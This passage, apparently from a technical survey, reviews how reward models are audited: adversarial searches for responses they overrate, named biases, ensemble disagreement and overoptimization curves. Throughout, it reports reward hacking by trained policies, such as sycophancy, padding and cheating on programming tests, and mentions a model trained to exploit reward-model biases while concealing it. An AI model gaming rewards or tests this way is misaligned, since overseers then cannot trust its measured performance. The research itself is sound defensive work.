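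Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models. For each model, four annotators checked about 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced which response. An attack succeeded if the annotators preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on the reward model's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

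| Target reward model | Flaw that Adv-RM found | Success of Adv-RM | Success of prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

With about 50 pairs, even the observed success rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 93%. The figures in the last column are about what ordinary ranking mistakes would produce, so prolonged training on the score alone may not have found any special weakness. The policies needed the second reward model's guidance to reach the flaws in the table reliably.

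The flaws were also fairly specific to each reward model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

Model judges were a poor replacement for the annotators in one case. The annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can fool the judges too.

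A preference for the other response shows that the reward model ranked the pair wrongly, but not how large its error was. The experiment with a simulated true reward gives some idea of the size. Bukharin and colleagues treated the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate them. They counted a response as a success only if its proxy reward was above average and its true reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt, using the most promising of four attempts per prompt, while prolonged ordinary training succeeded on about 1%.

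The evidence for REFORM comes from model judges. Pathmanathan and Huang trained Mistral 7B reward models on two safety datasets and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the generated responses were as good or bad as intended. REFORM was better than simpler methods at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. It was about as good as random edits, or prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes, at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated.

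Beigi and colleagues tested their method with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests. They used task measurements and GPT-4's classifications instead of human annotators. Training a Hacker on all three tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 69% and its rate of cheating from 4% to 60%. Training a Hacker only to exploit the programming task also raised its rate of sycophancy, from 36% to 59%, so a search aimed at one weakness can reveal another.

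Their detector, the Auditor, used information that had been lost in the proxy reward. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high proxy rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

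### Searching for named biases

Some searches return a description of a bias instead of a single response. A description such as "prefers three spaces between words" covers many responses and gives developers a specific bias to test for and fix.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model compare high- and low-scoring responses and propose traits that might explain the scores. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each trait while changing as little else as possible. A trait counted as a bias if adding it raised the average proxy reward but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising traits, generated variations on them and repeated the process.

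The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on prompts the search had not used. The search found the preference for triple spaces by chance. One sampled response contained a typo, which led the search to test spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spacing. The reward model gave lower scores for spelling errors and repeated words but higher scores for extra spaces.

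The reward model had a larger bias on questions about events that never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.5-point lead corresponds to a 92% chance of being preferred.

Some of the judge's other verdicts are open to dispute. One of the 10 confirmed biases was toward suggesting a mental health professional to a user whose belief in a conspiracy theory was causing distress, which many people would consider good advice. The size of a bias also depended on the prompts. Formatting an answer as a list raised the score by 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides but had almost no effect on a broad mixture of prompts.

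*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose traits that explain why a reward model scores one response above another. A proposal passes if adding the trait to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers its score. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. He, Wu and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and precise-looking statements of confidence.

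In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for written grading criteria that would lead a model judge to agree with one of OpenAI's reward models. For a reward model trained on the preferences of general users, the criteria rewarded concrete output, even with minor inaccuracies, and acceptance of the user's premise. A judge using these criteria matched about 76% of the reward model's preferences on new pairs, and a rare error could easily be among the remaining 24%.

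Other audits start with a known bias and measure it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available, on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced ranking accuracy by an average of 22.6%. On questions that the models ranked correctly without a user's suggestion, they favored a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. Some newer models penalized length so heavily that they preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, the reverse of the familiar bias toward long answers.

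Most of these measurements average over many prompts, so they can miss a severe but rare bias, as can the tests of typos and formatting by Zang and colleagues.

### Whether retraining on the finds helps

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 responses found by Adv-RM to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding many more of these responses made the results worse, perhaps because they were too similar to one another. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

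Pathmanathan and Huang retrained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B reward models on the responses REFORM found, then tested them on responses with added verbosity, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, these changes reduced ranking accuracy less than they had before retraining, although capitalization was an exception. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The improvement extended to changes that the search was not designed to produce, but a new search might still find responses that the retrained models overrate.

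Some of the improvement after retraining may come from having more data. He et al. checked this by training a second copy of each reward model with the same amount of additional general preference data. On a benchmark of reward model exploits, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with examples of the biases RewardExplainer found, but general data alone raised it to 76.2%. For another reward model, general data accounted for about 60% of the gain.

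Beigi and colleagues compared several defenses by training policies against each one. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last row, the Auditor reduces the reward of any response it flags as a suspected exploit.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
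| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the responses that either search found prevented much of the damage, but the policies still cheated on about a third of the programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to errors that its reward models share because they learned from the same data.

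A simpler repair sometimes works for known biases. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's activations for a bias and removed that component before computing the score. This reduced biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. It did not work for sycophancy or for preferences between the writing styles of different language models. Lamparth and colleagues found that even a successful repair can redirect optimization toward another flaw.

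### Why size and reachability belong together

A search can find a response that an optimizer would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of up to 133 tokens that the Starling reward model would score highly, using the model's gradients to choose promising token replacements in each of 1,000 rounds. The best string scored 2.24, while responses from the chat model that served as the base policy averaged 0.33. The string's log-probability under that chat model was about −1,340.

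Suppose a policy returns this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is then approximately

0.01 × [ln 0.01 + 1,340] ≈ 13 nats

The average proxy reward rises by 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.019. Kwa and colleagues print 0.026, which doesn't match their own figures. They note that keeping only high-scoring responses would gain far more reward for the same KL divergence. A divergence of 13 nats is enough to keep only the top 1 in 440,000 responses.

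A practical optimizer constrained by the base policy would be unlikely to find this string. Best-of-N would need about 10^582 draws to have a good chance of including it. With a KL penalty, β would have to be about 0.0014 for the string to make up half of the optimized policy's output, assuming every other response had the average score. At that β, a more ordinary text with a log-probability of −200 would need to score only 0.3 points above average to be just as common.

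Judging whether a find matters to a particular optimizer requires both its score and its probability. This string would look like a serious weakness if the search reported only its score, but its probability alone would not show how much an optimizer could gain from it.

The log-probability of one string can also make an error look harder to reach than it is, because any particular long response is improbable, even an ordinary one. How easily a policy can reach the error depends on the total probability of all responses with the same flaw. Suppose the reward model overrates responses without punctuation, and the base policy omits punctuation once in a million responses. Each of these responses might have a log-probability of −1,000, so producing a single one of them 1% of the time would add about 10 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Sampling from the whole group 1% of the time,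 in the base policy's proportions, would add only about 0.08 nats.

An auditor who finds such a response should therefore work out what makes the reward model overrate it, then estimate how often the base policy produces responses of that kind. The auditor can use the attacking policy as part of the proposal distribution for importance sampling, but the estimate will probably be too low if that policy exploits only one version of the flaw.

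### What a find or a failure implies

If the labels are correct, any overrated response the search finds gives a lower bound on the reward model's largest overstatement. If a response is overrated by five points, the largest overstatement is at least five points, and a stronger search may find a larger one. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning will not necessarily lose five points, because the reward model may score another response higher.

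This distinction matters for Adv-RM, which only requires the responses it finds to score above the average for the prompt. A response at the 60th percentile would outscore all 15 other draws less than 0.1% of the time, so best-of-16 would rarely return it even if the base policy produced it.

A failed search shows only that one method found no errors, and another method might still find them. In the simulated experiment, Bukharin and colleagues also tried TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. It tried dozens of edits per prompt but produced no response that met the stricter standard for a severe error, while Adv-RM produced one for every test prompt. An auditor who had used only word replacement could have wrongly concluded that the reward model had no severe errors.

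A search that finds no overrated response is informative only about optimizers that are no stronger than the search and choose from the same set of possible responses. If a search with a fixed amount of computation fails on all of 128 randomly chosen prompts, then by the rule of three it would succeed on at most about 2.3% of new prompts from the same source, with 95% confidence. This bound does not limit the share of prompts on which an error exists, and it does not cover an optimizer that trains for longer, starts from a different model or writes longer responses.

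Search methods also can't be ranked on a single scale of strength, because each may find errors that another misses. A gradient-based search can use information inside the reward model but may mostly search gibberish, while reinforcement learning uses only the scores but can learn patterns that work across many prompts. An auditor who wants to predict the result of reinforcement learning should therefore include a search that uses reinforcement learning, with at least as much computation as the run being predicted.

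An exhaustive search can rule out errors, but only in a very small space. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched exhaustively for the best- and worst-scoring single tokens, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses exhaustive token search too. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 one-token responses but 10 billion two-token responses. Kwa and colleagues say their setting has more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and that their search cannot rule out rewards extreme enough to cause the failure they describe.

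### Measuring how many errors a search misses

Planting known errors would make a failed search easier to interpret. An auditor could train copies of a reward model to overrate responses with particular traits, then run the search on those copies without revealing the traits. The share of planted errors the search finds is its detection rate.

If the search finds 30 of 40 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 87%. If a natural error is as easy to find as the planted ones, a search has about a 25% chance of missing it. An auditor who initially put the chance of such an error at 50% should lower it to 20% after a search fails to find one. The auditor should calculate separate detection rates for common and rare errors, since a search might find nearly every error that appears on all prompts but almost none that depend on an unusual phrase.

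The success rates for Adv-RM and REFORM measure how often a search found an error, not what share of the existing errors it found. A simulated true reward is not enough to calculate that share, because it can confirm the errors found but does not list the ones the search missed.

Wang and colleagues used synthetically injected biases to check their search's recall, the share of known biases it recovers. Researchers have also planted flaws in language models instead of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit reward model biases while concealing that it does so. Four human teams tried to uncover the hidden objective of the original version in an exercise.

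*Diff Mining* (2026) lists the 52 biases from that exercise, divided into training and test sets. Some have narrow triggers, such as a preference for color words in Spanish responses, which makes them useful stand-ins for rare errors. But the detection rate for finding what a language model has learned to exploit may not apply to the different task of searching a reward model for responses it overrates. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they are limited to errors someone thought of.

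## Disagreement among several reward models as a sign of error

Several reward models can fit the same preference data about equally well and still give different scores to unfamiliar responses. A developer can train a group of such models, called an ensemble, and treat a wide spread in their scores as a warning that at least one is wrong. Computing the spread requires no labels, so the developer can do it for every response. People can then label the responses with the widest spread, or the training procedure can reduce the reward for them. Adv-RM similarly uses a second reward model to guide its search for overrated responses.

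Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and another response scores of 2, 3 and 7. Both average 4, but the second is the obvious one to recheck. The first could still be a bad response that all three overrate by about the same amount.

Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so some developers train only a set of small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which introduces a method for collecting preference data, does this and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the scores. The method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger model during reinforcement learning.

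### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can reveal. They call each reward model a judge. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge j's score for a response to a given prompt is

score = q + b_j + c + u_j

Here q is the response's true reward, and b_j is an offset that judge j adds to every response to that prompt. The shared error c is the same for all judges but varies between responses, while the individual error u_j is specific to judge j. Both kinds of error have mean zero and are independent of each other. The individual errors are also independent between judges and have the same variance.

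Averaging the scores of J judges leaves c unchanged but lets the individual errors partly cancel. Apart from the offset, the error of the mean score therefore has

variance = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both q and c, because every judge's score contains them. If the judges have the same offset,

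expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

So averaging reduces only individual error, and disagreement measures only individual error.

For example, take two ensembles of four judges in which every judge has an error variance of 1. In the first ensemble, 0.65 of this variance is shared and 0.35 is individual, so the mean score has an error variance of 0.74 and the expected disagreement is 0.26. In the second, all of the variance is individual, so the mean score has an error variance of 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. Expected disagreement is nearly three times as high in the second ensemble, but the error variance of its mean score is about a third as large.

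Differences in offset also create disagreement, even though they don't affect which response is selected. Subtracting each judge's average score on the prompt removes them. The judges' scores also need a common scale, or the judge with the largest numbers will dominate both the mean and the spread.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives answers with bulleted lists two extra points. Lists may really make answers two points better, or the judges may share a two-point error. Each judge's scores would be the same in either case, no matter how many judges there are. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any quantity to the true reward and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Separating true reward from shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or an assumption about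 the form of the shared error.

### The effective number of judges

If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, the mean of J judges has the same error variance as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For four judges with a correlation of 0.65, this is 4/2.95, or about 1.4. Averaging them reduces the typical size of the error by 14%, whereas averaging four independent judges would halve it. A fifth judge would raise the effective number from 1.36 to only 1.39, and no number of judges could raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 1.5.

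In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The main test had 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, they were worth 2.0. Their majority vote on those pairs was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

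Using models from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and a panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.9 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Some of the shared errors on the sentence questions may come from debatable gold labels, since people often disagreed about the answers. But on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

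The effective number of judges describes typical errors and can miss rare ones. Suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, except that all four overrate one response in 10,000 by five points. This shared error adds only about 0.0025 to each judge's variance, so the effective number is 3.97, almost the 4 that fully independent judges would have. But 10,000 responses have a 63% chance of including at least one with the five-point shared error, while the largest ordinary error in the mean score would be about 1.9 points.

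Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose each of three judges errs on 10% of responses, and any two of them err together on 1%, as independent judges would. All three could then err together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of responses, whereas full independence would make it 0.1%.

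Chen also measured how often this happens, using 67 language models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 gave a wrong answer to 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times higher (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). There was no gap with only two models, but it grew as Chen added more. One would expect this if every model fails on certain problems. If all models fail on 1% of problems and otherwise err independently 20% of the time, two models both fail on 5% of problems and five models on 1.03%, but adding more models cannot bring the rate below 1%.

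These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, and there were only 17 failures. An error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found almost no joint failures when the models chose from a list of answers, but all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions when they had to write their own. A panel's record on multiple-choice tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often its members fail together on other tasks.

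### How much ensembles help

In the first major test of disagreement in language reward models, it correlated only weakly with error. For *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a different random final layer and a different random half of the data. To measure errors exactly, they trained another reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to label the ensemble's training data. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

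Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got better results from similar ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models from one pretrained model on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the final layer's initial weights and the order of the data. A larger reward model provided both the training labels and the gold labels. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

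With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models gave a final true reward about 30% higher than single models did on average, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, true reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when the lowest score was used or when the average was penalized for variance among the scores. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final true reward. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first four members.

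This design leaves out an important source of shared error, which is bias in human raters. Raters may consistently favor length or confident wording, and every reward model trained on their judgments can learn the same preference. The labels in this design came from the same model that defined true reward, so any bias in that model counted as correct. The deliberately wrong labels were random, so they did not favor any particular kind of response.

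Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of pretraining directly, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses, those with a different pretraining seed scored its choice lower than those with the same seed did. Reward models that share a pretrained model therefore tend to overrate the same responses.

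Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds also worked better than those whose members differed only in later training. In one summarization test with best-of-N, the selected summaries beat the base policy's 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only later training differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have made some of the same errors. Evaluation by a separate language model that had not seen this data showed more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

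Even the more diverse ensembles had errors that every member shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against one of these ensembles, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. Policies trained against single members of the ensembles changed in similar ways.

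Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models' scores may then be close together on the responses that most need checking.

Reward models built on different pretrained models might share fewer errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, even after controlling for the preference data. But different models can still share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models from different families. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the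 average reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit in two audits. The first used up to four reward models from three families to choose among 32 responses to each of 200 prompts. Another reward model served as the reference for true reward. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Using all four instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's reward from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model's responses and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another's. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

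The second audit used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, so it needed no learned reference. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on 120 problems, each with 32 answers from a small language model. With all five, the chosen answer was correct on 10% of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single reward models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). On a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, the overstatement was lower by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139).

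Averaging can reduce overstatement much more than it improves quality, because it makes the winning score less inflated even when the same answer wins. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer to about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble missed most of the possible improvement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including the minimum and a disagreement penalty, chose significantly better answers than the mean. Coste and colleagues found that conservative rules did better than the mean, but under much stronger selection, so the two results don't conflict. The language model here solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

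### Why a model is a poor reference

When there is no exact checker, researchers often use a stronger model as the reference for true reward. Suppose the reference's score is true reward plus its own error, η. If judge j's actual error is e_j, its measured error is

(true reward + e_j) − (true reward + η) = e_j − η

The reference's error η enters every judge's measured error as the same −η, so it looks like an error that all the judges share. It does not change the disagreement between judges, because it cancels when one judge's score is compared with another's.

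Errors in the reference can badly distort the effective number of judges. Suppose four judges and the reference all have independent errors with a variance of 1. Each judge's measured error then has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the reference. The judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5, which gives an effective number of 1.6 independent judges instead of the true 4. Afrin and Shihab's estimate of 1.5 came from an audit with a learned reference, so the true number could be higher.

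Two references can correct for this. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean score, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two references. The auditor measures the ensemble's error against each reference, multiplies the two results and averages the products over many responses:

average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = average of e²

Expanding the left side also gives terms in e × η₁, e × η₂ and η₁ × η₂, but these average to zero if the three errors are independent and each averages zero. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance was 0.625. With one reference, the estimate was 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63 when the variance of the reference's error was 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. With two references, it stayed at about 0.62. Afrin and Shihab also use the correction in a guarantee for best-of-N.

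The correction can fail completely if the references share the judges' errors. If the judges and both references all overrate long answers by the same amount, subtracting either reference's score from the ensemble's removes this error, so the audit does not detect it. If only the two references share an error, the audit overestimates the ensemble's error, just as it would with one reference.

Two learned references may disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models built on Llama and Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a learned judge. An exact checker that makes no mistakes would be enough by itself. For qualities that no program can check, an auditor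 could use two people who label independently, although they may also share biases.

### Using disagreement to choose what to relabel

Disagreement can still help an auditor decide which cases to check first. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 sentence questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. On the other 681, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time. Relabeling those 681 would have corrected about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, compared with about 191 if 681 questions had been chosen at random. It would have missed the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed. If the models had erred independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

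Disagreement has had mixed results as a way to choose which data to label when training a reward model. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and labeled the one on which their ensemble disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing by disagreement often helped on simulated control tasks with artificial labels, but when the labels came from crowdworkers, no method beat the same method with random selection. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studied reward models that grade each step of a solution, using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose what to label considerably reduced the cost of labeling without lowering performance.

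These experiments measure the benefit to training, which differs from the number of errors found. A case that reveals a serious error can be useful to an auditor even if training on it would barely change the reward model.

Disagreement also becomes less informative once a policy has been trained to avoid it. A penalty on disagreement discourages responses that only some reward models overrate, but not those that all of them overrate. In one of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with wrong labels, the variance between reward models rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. The smaller rise shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that the remaining high scores are correct.

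Disagreement between reward models can give a lower limit on their average error rate, even without labels. If two models rank 20% of response pairs in opposite orders, exactly one is wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Disagreement doesn't give a useful upper limit, because both models could be wrong on any of the pairs they agree about.

To estimate an error rate, an auditor therefore also has to label some responses on which the reward models agree, just as an auditor using a model judge has to label some that the judge did not flag. If the reward models agree on 95% of responses and the auditor finds no overrated responses in a random sample of 300 of these, then by the rule of three, overrated responses in that group could still make up to 0.95% of all responses.

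## Training and selection experiments that show which errors optimization finds

Researchers can use relabeling, adversarial search and disagreement to examine a reward model before anyone relies on it. They can get more direct evidence of harm by optimizing a policy against the reward model, collecting gold labels for the policy's responses, and comparing the change in true reward with the change expected from an earlier audit.

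The gold labels should come from a source that was not used in training, because the policy may otherwise have learned to exploit that source's errors too. Researchers also need labels at several strengths of optimization, such as different values of N or different saved versions of a policy. With only a single measurement at the end, they can't distinguish a policy that never improved from one that improved and then got worse.

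Most of these experiments report average true reward, which can barely change when the optimized policy makes rare but serious errors. If 0.2% of the policy's responses are dangerous and each lowers true reward by 5 points, the average falls by only 0.01. If people check 500 responses and find none that are dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. Labeling responses after optimization samples from the right distribution, but estimating a rare error rate still requires many labels.

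### The first overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because they could not afford enough human labels to measure overoptimization precisely. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

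Two curves fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the base policy:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here β is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If gold reward peaks at 4 nats (about N = 147), it returns to its starting level at 16 nats (about N = 24 million). The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

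Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, meaning that the same amount of optimization did less harm. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked responses little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain or harm, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

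They also ran an early test of whether an ordinary audit, measuring loss on held-out comparisons, predicts damage. They expected two reward models with the same loss to be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, but their best-of-1,000 results only weakly supported this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the curve and its peak must both depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found that α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

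The main weakness of this design is that any bias the proxy learns from the gold model counts as correct. The ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out every difference between the gold labels and what people want. The gold model may also score the unusual text of a heavily optimized policy incorrectly, in which case part of the measured fall is the gold model's own error. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating the curves, because more capable models might learn to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

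### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran RLHF with several reward models and put the resulting language models on Chatbot Arena, where people voted on their answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, tended to produce language models that did worse in these votes.

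Frick and colleagues built PPE, a benchmark that Gui and colleagues later used to test their tail-excess audit. PPE includes best-of-N curves up to N = 32 and records each curve's peak and its value at N = 32. The difference between the two is the loss from overoptimization, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. On the programming task, the curves of many reward models rose and then fell.

The benchmark uses N = 32 partly because this was thought to move the policy about as far as RLHF does. But best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the initial policy, and reinforcement learning can go much further. A curve that is still rising at N = 32 therefore gives little information about a run that does.

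*RewardBench 2* compared scores on its benchmark with the results of best-of-16 sampling for 113 reward models. The correlation was 0.87 across tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. It is probably this high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality, since a benchmark can separate good models from poor ones without ranking the best few correctly.

The results differed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies against 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on the test tasks. Benchmark scores helped identify the weakest reward models, but decent and good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies about as good as a comparison model that scored 60.3 on the test tasks. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different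 prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but produced much worse policies.

The reported result for each reward model came from the best saved version of the policy across several training settings. This is a sensible way to compare reward models for practical use, but it leaves out any later fall in true reward. If the policy found a severe flaw in a reward model only near the end of training, that model would look as good as one without the flaw.

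*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker rank correlations with later performance for benchmarks of individual users' preferences. On its own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and on two others they were at most 0.14. All of these values are odd multiples of 1/35, as rankings of six reward models would produce. With only six, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

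### Comparing an audit with exact true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a gold model by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision. A language model has to explain the decision by citing features, and its true reward is highest when it cites all the features that mattered and no others.

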